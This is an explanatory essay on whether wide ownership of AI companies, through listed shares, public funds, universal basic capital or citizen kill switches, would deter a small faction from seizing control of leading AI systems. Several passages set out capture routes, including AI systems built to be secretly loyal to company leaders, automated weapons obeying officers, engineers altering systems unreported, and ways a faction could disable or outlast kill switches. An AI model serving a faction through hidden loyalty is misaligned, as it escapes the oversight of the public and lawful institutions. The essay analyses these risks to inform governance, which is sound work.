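# Does wide ownership of AI companies deter a small group from seizing control of AI?

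## What capture, ownership and deterrence mean here

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and almost as few make or control the hardware that runs them. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, and report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Many writers on AI policy worry that a small group could seize an industry this concentrated. If AI came to do most of the work of offices, factories and armies, whoever controlled the systems might control the country.

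Wide ownership is one proposed safeguard against a small group seizing control of AI. If millions of people hold shares in AI companies, or some other claim on their revenue, they all stand to lose when somebody seizes those companies, which may deter anyone considering it. People also propose wide ownership as a way to share the income from AI if wages fall. Proposals often combine the two purposes, but a scheme can achieve one without the other. For example, a monthly dividend could support households without deterring a seizure, because whoever took control could keep paying it.

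### Capture, and who might attempt it

A faction is a small group that seeks control of leading AI systems without lawful consent. Capture means that a faction gains effective command of those systems by force, by stealth or by bending legal procedures. A faction has effective command if the systems do what it orders, even if it doesn't own the company.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to seize power. *AI-enabled power grabs*, a short profile from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes how each could do it. Company leaders could build systems that are secretly loyal to them, which governments and armies then adopt. Military officers could make automated weapons obey them where human soldiers might mutiny. A political leader, elected or not, could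 use AI surveillance and policing to suppress every challenger. The profile draws largely on Forethought's report, so the two amount to one opinion, but the list is sensible because these people are already the closest to having such power.

Capture is narrower than the "power concentration" that much of this literature discusses. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* covers both power grabs over existing institutions and economic forces that could make a company or country richer than the rest of the world combined. A company that became that rich lawfully would not have captured anything, and its shareholders should not be expected to resist, since they would benefit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes ownership in its definition of the danger, which is that power and resources gather with groups that have "access to or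 ownership of" powerful AI. Spreading shares more widely directly addresses concentrated ownership, but it is much less clear that it would stop a general who owns no shares but commands large forces.

What Stead and Hobbs call extreme concentration requires more than capture. AI must enable a small group to acquire power, the group must use that power to disempower most people, and the new order must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest it. Capture can happen well before the new order is entrenched, and deterrence has to work even earlier, while the faction is deciding whether to attempt capture.

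### Nationalisation is a different threat

A government may also nationalise an AI company, which here means taking it over with the backing of an elected majority, under a statute, and with the courts open to anyone who objects. Nationalisation may or may not involve expropriation, which is taking property or its value without adequate compensation. Expropriation is the kind of taking that the philosopher Nick Bostrom mainly has in mind in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He proposes that companies with wide international shareholding build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work), partly so that powerful shareholders have a personal reason to oppose expropriation.

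Share ownership can deter a majority by changing how its members vote. *Machiavellian Privatization* (Biais and Perotti, 2002) models a government that sells off state companies in a country with two parties. The voters in the middle initially favour redistribution, but if they get enough shares, they may vote against a left-wing party whose policies would cut the value of those shares. To get them to buy enough, the government often has to underprice and ration the shares, and in the extreme case it gives them away.

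Every step of that mechanism depends on elections. A faction that seizes control with troops, or with software secretly loyal to it, does not need votes, so the result does not apply to it. To deter such a faction, owners need some way other than an election to make their opposition matter.

However, nationalisation can become capture. An elected leader could nationalise a company lawfully and then keep its systems for himself, and Bostrom thinks it far from certain that a nationalised project would stay under democratic control. 80,000 Hours says stronger government oversight of AI companies might make a power grab harder for executives but easier for officials. A usable test is to call a takeover a capture once a later majority can no longer reverse it, even if it began lawfully. Until then, owners face a political dispute over property.

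### What an owner holds

A stake is any financial claim on AI assets or their revenue. An ordinary share combines several rights. The income right entitles the holder to dividends or sale proceeds, and the voting right lets the holder elect directors or decide company matters. The right to sell lets the holder choose when to cash out, which is a problem for the deterrence argument because an owner who can sell has less reason to resist a seizure of control.

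Companies can separate these rights. Bostrom imagines a company with three classes of shares, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If the public holds a million of the one-vote shares and the founders hold 2,000 of the thousand-vote shares, the founders cast two million of the three million votes, a two-thirds majority, with about 0.2 per cent of the shares. The public has a right to income but cannot outvote the founders. Shares like the founders', which carry far more votes than their portion of the company's value would give them, are called supervoting shares. A real AI company's charter determines how closely it resembles this example.

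All of these rights are also legal claims, so their value depends on courts enforcing them. *Keeping capital is the challenge*, an online essay, points out that most savers assume, without noticing, that the law will step in if someone steals their shares or denies them their votes. It usually does in ordinary times, but the deterrence argument requires the stake to matter even when the faction may also control the courts.

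### The forms a stake can take

Listed shares trade on a stock exchange, so anyone with savings and a broker can buy them. They often come with all the rights just described. But wealthy households own a disproportionate share of public corporations (Eldar and Van Loo, 2025, *Unequal Ownership*).

Employee equity is shares, or options to buy shares at a set price, that a company grants to its staff. Staff usually earn it over several years, and while the company is private they can seldom sell it without the company's permission. Management therefore has power over these owners that it lacks over members of the public who buy shares on the stock market.

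Pension funds and index funds pool the savings of many people (an index fund buys shares in every company on a published list). The savers receive the returns, but the fund managers normally cast the shareholder votes. A teacher with a pension may own a small part of an AI company without knowing it.

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an overview from the research organisation Epoch AI, distinguishes Alaska's fund, which distributes dividends, from Norway's, which helps to pay for public services. In both cases the state holds the voting rights, and citizens have no share of the fund to sell.

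Under universal basic capital, the government gives each citizen personal ownership of shares, perhaps in an index fund or specifically in AI companies, and may restrict sales. If the shares carry votes, citizens cast them without going through the state.

Profit-sharing gives recipients fewer rights than any of these. A company pays part of its profit to its workers or the public under a contract or law. The recipients get income but no vote, and usually nothing they can sell.

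Universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, is not a stake in this sense, even if a tax on AI companies pays for it, because recipients have a claim only on the government's budget. Trammell and Ho rank the public schemes by how much control over capital they give citizens. Basic income comes near the bottom because citizens can influence companies only through the lawmakers they elect. A sovereign wealth fund adds the powers of a shareholder, and its dividends continue if the company moves abroad. Universal basic capital lets citizens hold capital directly, without the state as an intermediary. At the top is universal basic capital with kill switches, devices that would let each citizen shut down a specific piece of equipment. Trammell and Ho admit that the ranking is rough, since a democratically run fund that votes a large block of shares aggressively might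 give citizens more say than millions of separate holdings would.

People could spend a basic income on shares, but Trammell and Ho give reasons for a state to hand out shares instead of cash. One reason is the deterrence argument in economists' terms. Concentrated control of capital endangers everyone, including people who never traded in it, so each person's shareholding also protects their neighbours. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American Founders' case for widespread gun ownership. The comparison also shows a weakness in the argument. If my shares protect my neighbour, he can leave the defence to me. This is the collective action problem, in which each person gains from a common defence but would rather others provided it.

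### Deterrence as a chain

To deter someone is to discourage them from an act they would otherwise commit. Most of the theory comes from military strategy, and *Understanding Deterrence*, a chapter on American defence policy, uses the standard distinction between denial and punishment. Denial means making the act unlikely to succeed, as shareholders would if they could vote out a scheming chief executive before he was ready to act. Punishment means imposing penalties afterwards, which is what shareholders would have to rely on if they could only sue him later.

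Suppose the faction has a chance *p* of success, gains *G* if it succeeds and loses *L* if it fails. If it weighs gains and losses evenly, it holds back when *p* × *G* is smaller than (1 − *p*) × *L*, that is, when *p* is below *L* / (*G* + *L*). If the gain is nine times the loss, resistance has to push the chance of success below one in ten. Command of the leading AI systems would be an enormous gain, so a mild inconvenience from shareholders will not deter the faction.

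*What Deters and Why*, a study for the United States Army by Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, examines what makes deterrence between states succeed. The study identified twelve variables, according to NSI's 2018 summary of a talk by Mazarr, also titled *What Deters and Why*. They include how motivated the aggressor is and how explicit the defender is about what it seeks to prevent and how it would respond. The second variable fits shareholders poorly. A hundred million owners of index funds have nobody to issue a warning for them, as a government can for a state, so the faction has to guess what they would do.

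For wide ownership to deter capture, all of the following have to hold:

1. The owner would lose by the seizure.
2. The owner knows it.
3. The owner prefers to resist, even if the faction offers a buy-off, meaning a payment or promise in return for standing aside.
4. The owner has some means to resist, such as a vote that counts, a court that will act, labour to withhold or a switch to throw.
5. Enough owners can act together before the faction has finished.
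6. The faction foresees all this and holds back.

Suppose forty households jointly own a block of flats and a repair fund of £20,000, or £500 each, and the treasurer is thinking of emptying the fund. Any one of the following failures would be enough to let him take it. If the money belonged to an outside landlord, the households would lose nothing and have no reason to act. If only the treasurer sees the bank statements, they never find out. He could promise £600 each to 21 households, which makes a majority better off than if he were honest and still leaves him £7,400. If the rules let nobody else block a payment or remove him, the other households can only complain. Forty households can easily split the bill for a £5,000 lawyer, but a household hiring her alone would pay ten times its share of the fund. If they meet only once a year, they will agree to hire her too late, because a bank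 transfer takes an afternoon. And if the treasurer believes that nobody would act, he goes ahead even when they would have stopped him.

A long chain can also be unlikely to hold even when each link is likely to. If each of the six links had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the whole chain would hold about 26 per cent of the time. The 80 per cent figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these chances.

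A faction with advanced AI could attack some of the links on purpose. 80,000 Hours uses the phrase "epistemic interference" for the erosion of people's ability to understand events and coordinate in their own interests. Secrecy about what the systems can do, or AI advisers biased towards the companies that built them, would keep owners from knowing they were losing anything. Very fast AI progress would give them less time to organise.

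A faction is deterred by its beliefs about the resistance it would face, so one that wrongly expected fierce resistance would also hold back. A bluff might work for a while against army officers who knew little about the company. It is unreliable against the company's own leaders, who know the shareholders and how they vote better than anyone else does.

Four positions follow from disagreements over which links hold:

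- Owners will defend the institutions that protect their shares, so the more people who hold a stake, and the more powerful they are, the safer those institutions become; Bostrom's proposal rests partly on this hope.
- An income right restrains nobody by itself, and a faction will respect only votes that can remove it or physical control over the machines.
- Citizens need a public fund to act for them as one large shareholder, provided that the fund does not become one more instrument of the head of government.
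- Once AI can replace workers and soldiers, shares will protect no one, a view that *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) puts in its title.

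## The case that many owners will defend the institutions that protect their shares

The hopeful view of wide ownership is that shareholders will defend the law that protects their shares, so a faction would have to overcome both the shareholders and the law. Bostrom gives the fullest version of this view for AI. Economists who studied the sale of state companies in the 1990s had already made a similar argument about elections, with voters in the role Bostrom gives to investors.

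### What Bostrom proposes

In the full version of open global investment, one or more AI companies list their shares on a stock exchange and sell them to a wide range of investors. Buyers may include private investors anywhere, sovereign wealth funds, charities and foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. The American government promises not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or make foreigners sell their shares. The company places some of its data centres abroad, so that a government that seized everything within its borders would not get the whole company.

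Bostrom wants the state to give up its power to take the company but keep its power to regulate it. The state could still ban a product, or halt work on stronger systems until the company meets a safety standard.

Bostrom is not firmly committed to the proposal. In a preface for LessWrong, an online forum where people debate the risks of AI, he calls it "basically the status quo" and says he wants a developed version to compare with national or international AI projects. He intends it only for the stage between today's AI and full superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), after which governance may have to change fundamentally. The shares have to protect the companies only during that transition, so showing that they become worthless afterwards would not refute him.

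### Why powerful shareholders might resist

Bostrom's mechanism depends mainly on elites. The "powerful actors" whom he wants as shareholders include capital owners and political representatives. If they back a seizure, they lose the value of their shares and risk undermining the legal framework that protects everything else they own. A senator whose money is all in farmland already faces the legal risk. If she also owned AI shares, she would expect to lose money from a seizure even if she believed that the confiscation would stop at AI.

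Bostrom compares this to how multinational companies sometimes bring in prominent local business families as co-investors when they build expensive infrastructure in a country with unreliable courts. A minister who wants to confiscate a power station would then be taking it from people who may have direct access to the president. This protection depends on how much influence those few families have, so giving every villager one share would not replace it. Bostrom cites no cases or figures here, so the comparison explains the mechanism but does not test it.

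He argues that AI companies need such allies by comparing them with American defence companies, which protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading their factories across politically important districts. An AI company probably won't employ many people for its size, and the public may blame it for the jobs it automates, so few members of Congress will defend it to protect local jobs. Its shares would have to give influential people in many places a reason to object, as factories do for a defence company.

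Ordinary shareholders matter less to this argument. Bostrom worries that a public with no shares might come to resent a privately owned AI company, so he would like states and pension funds to own part of it. But he counts on people whom officials already listen to to oppose a seizure. That makes several of the conditions for deterrence easier to meet, because a few thousand wealthy investors follow events closely, employ lawyers and know one another. However, a faction could also find them easily, and it would need to buy off far fewer people.

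### Two vetoes, and a place for rivals

Bostrom also expects private ownership to divide power, because anything important would need the consent of both the company and the government. A state project modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, would need only the government's consent. He points out that just a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt died.

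Two vetoes protect the public well only if their holders decide independently. Suppose a president and a chief executive would each go along with an abuse one time in five. The abuse would get past both one time in twenty-five if they decide independently, but one time in five if the president can make the company agree.

The US government has many ways to make a company comply without owning it. Bostrom notes that in the defence industry it is the main buyer, grants security clearances, stations officials at contractors' sites and can order companies to put its work first. He also suggests closer ties if AI develops too fast for ordinary regulation, such as government representatives inside the company or a public-private partnership. Those officials might catch an executive trying to seize control of AI, but they would also give a president with the same aim more ways to make the company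 comply.

A rival state with no stake in American AI has reason to race against it or sabotage it. If that state and its wealthy citizens own shares, they gain when the American company succeeds, and they can vote on what it does. They may also have stronger means of resistance than American shareholders do. A foreign government could seize data centres on its territory if Washington broke its promises, and Bostrom imagines a kill switch that several countries would jointly control.

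He thinks shares would certainly not persuade America's rivals to abandon their own AI projects at present, though they might reduce the urgency or scale of those projects. A rival could trust Washington completely to respect its shares and still build its own systems, because the United States might refuse to export its most capable AI, and dividends would not compensate a government for falling behind militarily.

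Bostrom also considers whether anyone needs more than a tiny stake. If AI leads to astronomical wealth, someone who owns ten solar systems can satisfy nearly any personal need as well as someone who owns a thousand galaxies. He answers that such prospects may not feel real enough to reassure people, and that many care about their position relative to others. A shareholding they can look up today might reassure them more. But if a tiny stake would satisfy most people, a faction could buy them off with one.

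### How widely the shares would spread

Bostrom argues that his proposal is fairer than a national project, and supports this with a rough calculation of inequality. The calculation uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and close to 1 when one person holds everything.

The coefficient for world wealth is about 0.89. Standard databases lack a precise figure for shares, so Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92, reasoning that ownership of financial assets is even more unequal than ownership of wealth in general. In the United States, for example, the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of listed shares but only about 35 per cent of all wealth.

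He then imagines that the United States nationalises AI and that every American has an equal stake. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population. If everyone in the world is ranked from the smallest stake to the largest, the curve of their cumulative share of the project stays at zero for the first 95.8 per cent of people and then rises in a straight line to 100 per cent. The area under the curve is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so it is 0.021. The Gini coefficient is 1 minus twice that area, or about 0.96. By this measure, ownership of the national project would be more unequal than share ownership is worldwide.

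The comparison rests on several assumptions:

- People would own AI shares in about the same pattern as they own shares in general.
- All Americans would have equal stakes in the national project, which is generous to it, and foreigners would have none.
- The national project would stay under democratic control, which Bostrom doubts.
- Money and influence would spread in the same way, so that one number can describe both.

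The last assumption is the weakest. Supervoting shares give some owners influence out of proportion to their financial stake, as in Bostrom's example of three share classes. Even without such shares, three asset managers (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street) control roughly a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. Bostrom mentions this and compares it to representative democracy, in which many people choose who will decide for them. The comparison is loose, since people mostly choose funds for their returns and fees.

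The share held by the top 1 per cent, another common measure of inequality, reverses the ranking. If Americans shared a national project equally, any 1 per cent of the world's people could hold at most 24 per cent of it, because Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population. Under open investment the top 1 per cent would hold more, because the richest 1 per cent own almost half of the world's wealth and presumably a larger part of its shares. The national project still has the worse Gini coefficient because so many people would own nothing. The Gini coefficient matters more if the aim is to give as many people as possible a stake, and the top 1 per cent's share if the fear is that the largest shareholders might themselves become the faction.

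Bostrom adds that taxes would increase the advantage of open investment, since governments in many countries would tax the company's profits or its shareholders' gains and spend the revenue on their citizens. This strengthens his argument about fairness but does little for deterrence, because public services, like a basic income, don't give people an ownership stake to defend.

### The law that the shares depend on

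Bostrom thinks ordinary property law is a better foundation for shareholders' claims than a special treaty, and he cites cases in which the United States broke international commitments. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1943 and 1944 that their countries would continue to cooperate fully on atomic energy after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, but the army seized them in 1876–77, after prospectors found gold. When an act of Congress conflicts with an earlier treaty, American courts must follow the act, so the other party has no remedy in those courts. But the Fifth Amendment requires due process and just compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue under it too.

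Bostrom lists exceptions to the protection of property. In 1935 the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the government cancel clauses that promised payment in gold. Japanese Americans lost property when the government interned them during the Second World War. Emergency laws have let presidents freeze foreigners' assets. Bostrom takes the rarity of such cases as evidence that the protection is strong, but he picked examples rather than counting takings systematically. The exceptions also happened during crises, such as a depression and a war, and a faction would probably act in a crisis or declare one.

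The Fifth Amendment also protects the value of owners' shares much better than their control of the company. The government may take a company if it pays a fair price. The former shareholders would then have little to complain about financially, but the government would control the company's AI systems.

One commenter on LessWrong asked whether open global investment would suit China, where property law is weaker and the ruling party interferes more. Bostrom replied that a Chinese version would by definition give investors reasonably reliable protection, so weak law makes that version less likely but not less desirable. His reply is consistent, but in it he concedes that open global investment needs the rule of law to begin with. For shareholding to protect institutions under attack, owners must also be willing to demand the rule of law when they can no longer count on it.

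Post-communist countries faced that question in the 1990s, when they needed a whole new set of institutions quickly, and Russia and many others chose to privatise state companies as fast as possible (Hoff and Stiglitz 2004, *After the Big Bang*). *The Transition Process in Postcommunist Societies* (Hoff and Stiglitz 2004) examines what can keep people from demanding the rule of law in such an economy. An owner who doubts that the courts will ever protect his factory might not demand it, because he can sell the machines and move the money abroad. He then has little left for the courts to protect, and he may have reason to fear them. A shareholder can leave even faster, by selling his shares.

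### Two models of owners who vote

Other economists studied whether new shareholders would use their votes to stop later governments from taking companies back. Schmidt, in *The political economy of mass privatization and the risk of expropriation* (2000), models Eastern European countries in which some private companies will succeed and others will fail. The government first decides how to distribute the shares. A later government may then take from the successful companies to subsidise the failing ones, either through taxes or, as Schmidt notes, by renationalising them. That government follows the median voter, the one in the middle when everyone is lined up by how much taking they want, because the policy she prefers can win a majority.

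Schmidt finds that the more shares a government gives away to the population, the less expropriation follows. Giving everyone a diversified holding works better than giving each company's shares to its own insiders. The government should also discourage people from selling their shares for cash.

A hypothetical example shows why diversification matters. Suppose a country has ten companies with 1,000 workers each. Three succeed and are worth 100 per worker, and seven fail and are worth nothing. The government proposes to take half the value of the successful companies, 150,000 in all, and give it to the failing ones, but a fifth is wasted in the transfer. If the workers own their own companies, the 7,000 at the failing companies gain about 17 each and outvote the 3,000 who lose 50 each. If everyone instead owns an equal part of all ten companies, each person loses 15 through the successful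 companies and gets back 12 through the failing ones, so nobody who thinks only of their shares votes for the proposal.

Employee equity in AI companies resembles the insider version. Someone whose savings are all in a company that has fallen behind loses nothing when a government seizes the leading company, and might benefit if the government then shares that company's technology. An index fund that holds every AI company gives its owners a more consistent reason to object to a seizure. Bostrom notes that investors can spread their money across all the likely winners. His proposal relies on listed shares, so it fits less well with Schmidt's advice on selling.

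Biais and Perotti, in *Machiavellian Underpricing*, the 1998 working version of their article, set out how a government can use cheap shares to win the voters in the middle, or median class, away from an opposition that favours redistribution. Neither party can bind itself in advance to a policy, so the government cannot rely on promises. Instead it changes what voters want:

1. The government sets the price of the shares and the rules for rationing them.
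2. Citizens decide whether to buy.
3. An election takes place, and the median class decides it.
4. The winner carries out the policy that its supporters want, and the shares keep or lose their value.

The government generally may not sell to one class and exclude another, so it has to make the sale attractive to the buyers it wants. It sets a low price, which draws more orders than it can fill, and then rations the shares in a way that appeals mainly to those buyers. For example, it could limit the size of each person's order, which would hardly affect a small saver.

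Suppose a share will be worth 100 if the government wins and 40 if the opposition does, and a typical middle-class voter expects to gain 120 from the opposition's policies. If she owns one share, she would lose 60 and gain 120 from an opposition win, so she votes for the opposition. With two shares she is indifferent, and with three she votes for the government.

Whether a voter buys a share depends on what she expects her neighbours to do. If enough of them buy, their votes will keep the government in office, and a share priced at 70 is a bargain. If too few buy, the opposition will win and the share will be worth only 40. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. At any price below 40, a share is worth buying whatever she expects. Giving the shares away also removes the reason to expect the opposition to win, because people then own shares whatever they believe about one another.

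Inequality makes it harder to shift votes by selling shares. Biais and Perotti reason that in a more unequal society the median class is poorer and less willing to buy shares, so the government has to lower the price further. Redistribution is also worth more to that class. If the voter in the example stood to gain 240 from redistribution instead of 120, she would need five shares to change sides, and the government might not have five to give her. They find that shifting votes can become impossible, either because inequality is extreme or because the government first has to give too much to company insiders.

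Founders, staff and early investors already hold a large part of AI companies, so a government that wanted to spread ownership more widely would have to buy their shares or dilute them. If AI lowers wages, most people will have more to gain from redistribution, and they would oppose it only if they owned much more stock.

As evidence for the model, Biais and Perotti cite a 1998 study by Jones and colleagues, which supports their prediction about underpricing. The study is evidence about how governments price shares, but it doesn't show that the buyers went on to vote differently.

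### When most people would support a seizure

Shareholders may react differently to a government that takes AI companies for everyone than to a faction that takes them for itself. Suppose AI shares are worth an average of 100 per person, and any seizure destroys 30 per cent of their value because engineers leave and customers go elsewhere. A government that divides the remaining value equally gives each person 70, while a faction that keeps 90 per cent of it and divides the rest equally gives each person 7.

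| Owner | Holds now | After equal redistribution | After seizure by a faction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth own 90%: a person in the top tenth | 900 | 70 | 7 |
| Top tenth own 90%: anyone else | 11 | 70 | 7 |
| Equal ownership: everyone | 100 | 70 | 7 |

If the top tenth own 90 per cent, most people gain 59 from redistribution and lose 4 to a faction, so they support redistribution and oppose the faction. If everyone owns the same amount, each person loses 30 to redistribution and 93 to a faction, so everybody opposes both. More generally, a majority opposes equal redistribution only when the median person holds more than 70, which is each person's equal share of what would be left.

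Equal ownership therefore makes a large difference against a redistributing majority, since it turns nine-tenths of the population from supporters into opponents. It doesn't change anyone's side against a faction, but it gives those nine-tenths a stronger motive to resist. Each would lose 93 instead of 4, and many people would make little effort to prevent a loss of 4. Under concentrated ownership, the top tenth bear about 96 per cent of all the losses to a faction. Bostrom's reliance on elites makes sense in that case, because they are the only people with much to lose.

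The result also depends on the assumption that a seizure destroys 30 per cent of the value. If it destroyed 90 per cent, redistribution would pay only 10 per person, and even the small owners would vote against it. Moving data centres abroad is supposed to work in this way, by reducing what a government can seize.

The faction can also choose how much to pay people. If it paid each person slightly more than 11, most people in the unequal world would lose nothing, and the faction would still keep about 84 per cent of what remained. With equal ownership it could not compensate everyone, because each person held 100 and only 70 per person would be left.

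### Who deserves a stake, and who has none

The first objections to Bostrom's paper were also about who would own the shares. A LessWrong commenter complained that the proposal would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors, who in the commenter's view had made a catastrophe more likely and did not deserve to be rewarded for it. The commenter had turned down an invitation to invest in the AI company Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, and recalled that the invited investors would have had no votes because the manager of a pooled investment vehicle would have cast them.

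Bostrom answers that the economy seldom rewards people according to how much they raise or lower such risks, and that governments should hesitate to punish people retroactively for investing under the existing rules. Governments could still tax the winners more heavily. He suggests an extra 10 percentage points on gains above a trillion dollars, or above 1 per cent of national income. Only rates close to 100 per cent would amount to confiscation and contradict the model.

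This deals with the unfairness reasonably well, but it creates a problem for deterrence. Shareholders lose money from heavy taxes and strict safety rules as well as from a seizure. Another commenter warned that investing in a leading AI company creates a moral hazard, because an investor who lobbies for regulation reduces his own wealth. If wide ownership gives thousands of influential people a reason to oppose anything that lowers the share price, it weakens the government's veto, which is half of the protection Bostrom wants.

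Bostrom himself raises the objection that people in poor countries would hold very little. He replies that they would probably have even less influence under an American state project or a privately held company. Governments, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares on behalf of people who cannot afford them, and consult those people on how to vote. This is a fair comparison between the available options. However, somebody who owns nothing has no shares to defend, and in the example above would gain 70 from equal redistribution and 7 even from a faction. Bostrom's answer shows that poor people might be no worse off under his proposal, but it gives them no financial reason to protect it.

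### From a hostile majority to a faction

Schmidt's model, like Biais and Perotti's, is about a majority taking from owners, which requires winning votes and revealing its policy before the election. A faction can hide its plan and doesn't need votes, so the owners' opposition would have to stop it somewhere other than at the election.

A faction trying to seize control may need the cooperation of particular people. A general may need officers to obey him, and an executive may need engineers to alter the AI systems without reporting it. If those officers and engineers own shares that would lose their value in a seizure, they have one more reason to refuse. This deterrent works only while the faction needs people's help. It fits Bostrom's account of local co-investors better than it fits the voting models, because it depends on whether the people the faction needs own shares, however few those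 people are.

People also risk more by resisting than by voting. Voting takes an hour and is secret, whereas an engineer who exposes his chief executive may lose his career and, under a violent faction, much more. In the unequal version of the example, most people would lose 4. Hardly anyone would take a serious personal risk to prevent that loss, even if they were certain to succeed.

A large shareholding can also deter its owner from attempting a seizure, because he would forfeit the shares if it failed. Suppose a founder would gain 900 (*G*) from a successful seizure and lose shares worth 100 (*L*) in a failed one. By the formula *L* / (*G* + *L*), he goes ahead if his chance of success is better than one in ten. If his shares were worth 300, he would need better than one in four. Spreading ownership more widely may therefore remove some of this restraint. But if the founder's shares also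 carry most of the votes, they make a seizure easier.

Shareholders could also lose to insiders without any visible seizure. One forum commenter pointed out that the people who direct a company often benefit from it more than its other shareholders do, and that the builders of a superintelligence could influence it to favour them. Bostrom replied that officials, university heads and charity executives also misuse their positions, and that the objection counts against his model only if the problem is worse in companies. His reply is sound for someone choosing between a company and a state project, but it doesn't show how the other shareholders could notice or undo what the builders had done.

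Another commenter found nothing in the paper about a company that tries to take over the world with its own AI. Bostrom answered that the host government might guard against this, for example by scrutinising AI companies closely. He added that a government laboratory could attempt the same thing and that having two vetoes might be an advantage, though he called the matter complicated. In his answer, the government stops a faction inside the company, and shareholders play no part.

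## The view that only votes and physical control restrain a faction

On a less hopeful view than Bostrom's, a faction cares whether the owners who would lose from a seizure could resist it, and very little about how many people it would make poorer. Owners might be able to obstruct a faction with a vote that can remove a director or a switch that stops a machine, but not with a dividend.

Trammell and Ho come close to this view when they rank schemes by how much control citizens have over capital, though they worry about more than a coup. They ask what would keep the payments coming once people's labour is worth little. Imagining that the payments stop is still a good test of each scheme, because it shows what the recipient would have left.

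### What a citizen could do if the payments stopped

Philanthropy ranks last. The owners of the robots give away some of their income, and people who don't receive a gift can only ask again. Trammell and Ho describe how such giving might last if the owners want to keep cooperating with one another and make that cooperation conditional on each owner's annual transfer to the rest of the population. But the recipients are not party to this arrangement, so they have no claim to enforce if the owners renegotiate it. Trammell and Ho know of no one who proposes relying on this.

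If the state stopped paying a universal basic income, a citizen could vote for lawmakers who promise to restore the payments, or sue if a statute entitles her to them. Both remedies depend on that same state. She might have protected herself earlier by borrowing against her future payments to buy assets, but the government may restrict such borrowing to keep people from impoverishing themselves.

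If a company withholds dividends from a sovereign wealth fund, the fund can vote against the company's directors. If the government collects the dividends and keeps them, citizens can respond only through elections and lawsuits, because the same government casts the fund's votes. A faction that included the head of government could gain a large shareholder's powers as well as control of the treasury.

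Universal basic capital lets her act as a shareholder. She can vote against the directors, sue the company, or sell her shares if the scheme allows it. If her shares carried no votes, she could only sue or sell, and even if they did, founders with supervoting shares could outvote her. Trammell and Ho imagine new kinds of company in which minority shareholders could veto certain changes of policy. Such a veto might block a suspicious decision while the company still follows its own rules. After a faction has taken over, the veto helps only if staff and courts still enforce those rules.

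Kill switches are the strongest form of control. They would let a citizen shut down, redirect or even destroy her equipment, so if her payments stopped, she could act without waiting for a judge, a minister or a board. Trammell and Ho concede that this may sound cartoonish, and that a bad design would bring immense risks to critical infrastructure. They include it to show what tangible control over capital would mean in the extreme case.

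### Why the state might supply control instead of cash

Cash would let people decide how much control to buy. Someone with a basic income could buy bonds, non-voting shares, slightly more expensive voting shares or a family farm. They could also spend it all and trust that the next payment will arrive. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might not leave this choice to individuals.

People may save too little or invest badly. They are used to supporting themselves by working and to the state looking after them, so they may not prepare for a world where they can rely on neither.

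Concentrated control also poses a danger to everyone. Trammell and Ho give the example of self-replicating autonomous drones, which the wealthiest people could easily mobilise to gain undue political or economic influence. Letting investors choose whether to buy votes might not prevent this. Suppose a voting share costs £103 and an otherwise identical non-voting share costs £100. One small investor's votes will not change who runs the company, so she sensibly buys the non-voting share and saves £3. If ten million small investors do the same, the votes go to people who wanted control enough to pay for it. A state could prevent this by giving everyone voting shares and forbidding them to sell the votes.

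The remaining reason is cost. A large fund may be able to buy shares in private companies that small savers cannot invest in, and it can coordinate the votes on its citizens' shares. The state might also install kill switches more cheaply, or at least sooner, than millions of small shareholders could by asking for such an intrusive and unprecedented change.

However, a state that supplies physical controls in bulk can keep some power over them. A government that installed fifty million kill switches would choose the manufacturer and the specifications, and could secretly keep an override. Providing the switches jointly could therefore save money but still leave citizens dependent on an institution that a faction might capture.

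### Switching off machines as a strike

Trammell and Ho compare kill switches to strikes. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, and they suggest that technology was part of the reason. Elites benefited when workers had skills and decent working conditions, and literate townspeople could more easily organise a strike if they were denied political representation. Once robots do all the work, a strike by people would not halt production, but citizens with kill switches could switch off their machines instead.

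As in a strike, the pressure would grow with the number of people who joined in. If fifty million citizens each controlled an equal part of the equipment and a fifth of them switched their part off, a fifth of the equipment would stop.

But a faction may find machines easier to deal with than strikers. Forcing a miner back to work takes guards, and he may work badly on purpose, whereas a machine works normally once somebody has removed its off switch. Idle machines also put pressure on a faction only if it needs them. A faction that commanded the data centres and an army of drones could do without warehouse robots for a long time.

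The owner is more likely to use her kill switch if the faction has stopped paying her. Suppose her machine earns her £10,000 a year. If the payments have stopped, she loses no income by switching the machine off, so her threat to do so is believable. If the faction has seized control but still pays her, she would have to give up £10,000 a year to deprive it of one fifty-millionth of the equipment. Few people would do that unless they expected millions of others to join them. Kill switches would therefore protect citizens' income better than they would stop a faction willing to keep paying it.

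Most existing kill switches serve a different purpose from a citizen's switch, which would have to work against an operator who wanted to disable it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that they are standard in refineries and chemical plants, where they halt a process when conditions become hazardous. The operator of a refinery wants the switch to work.

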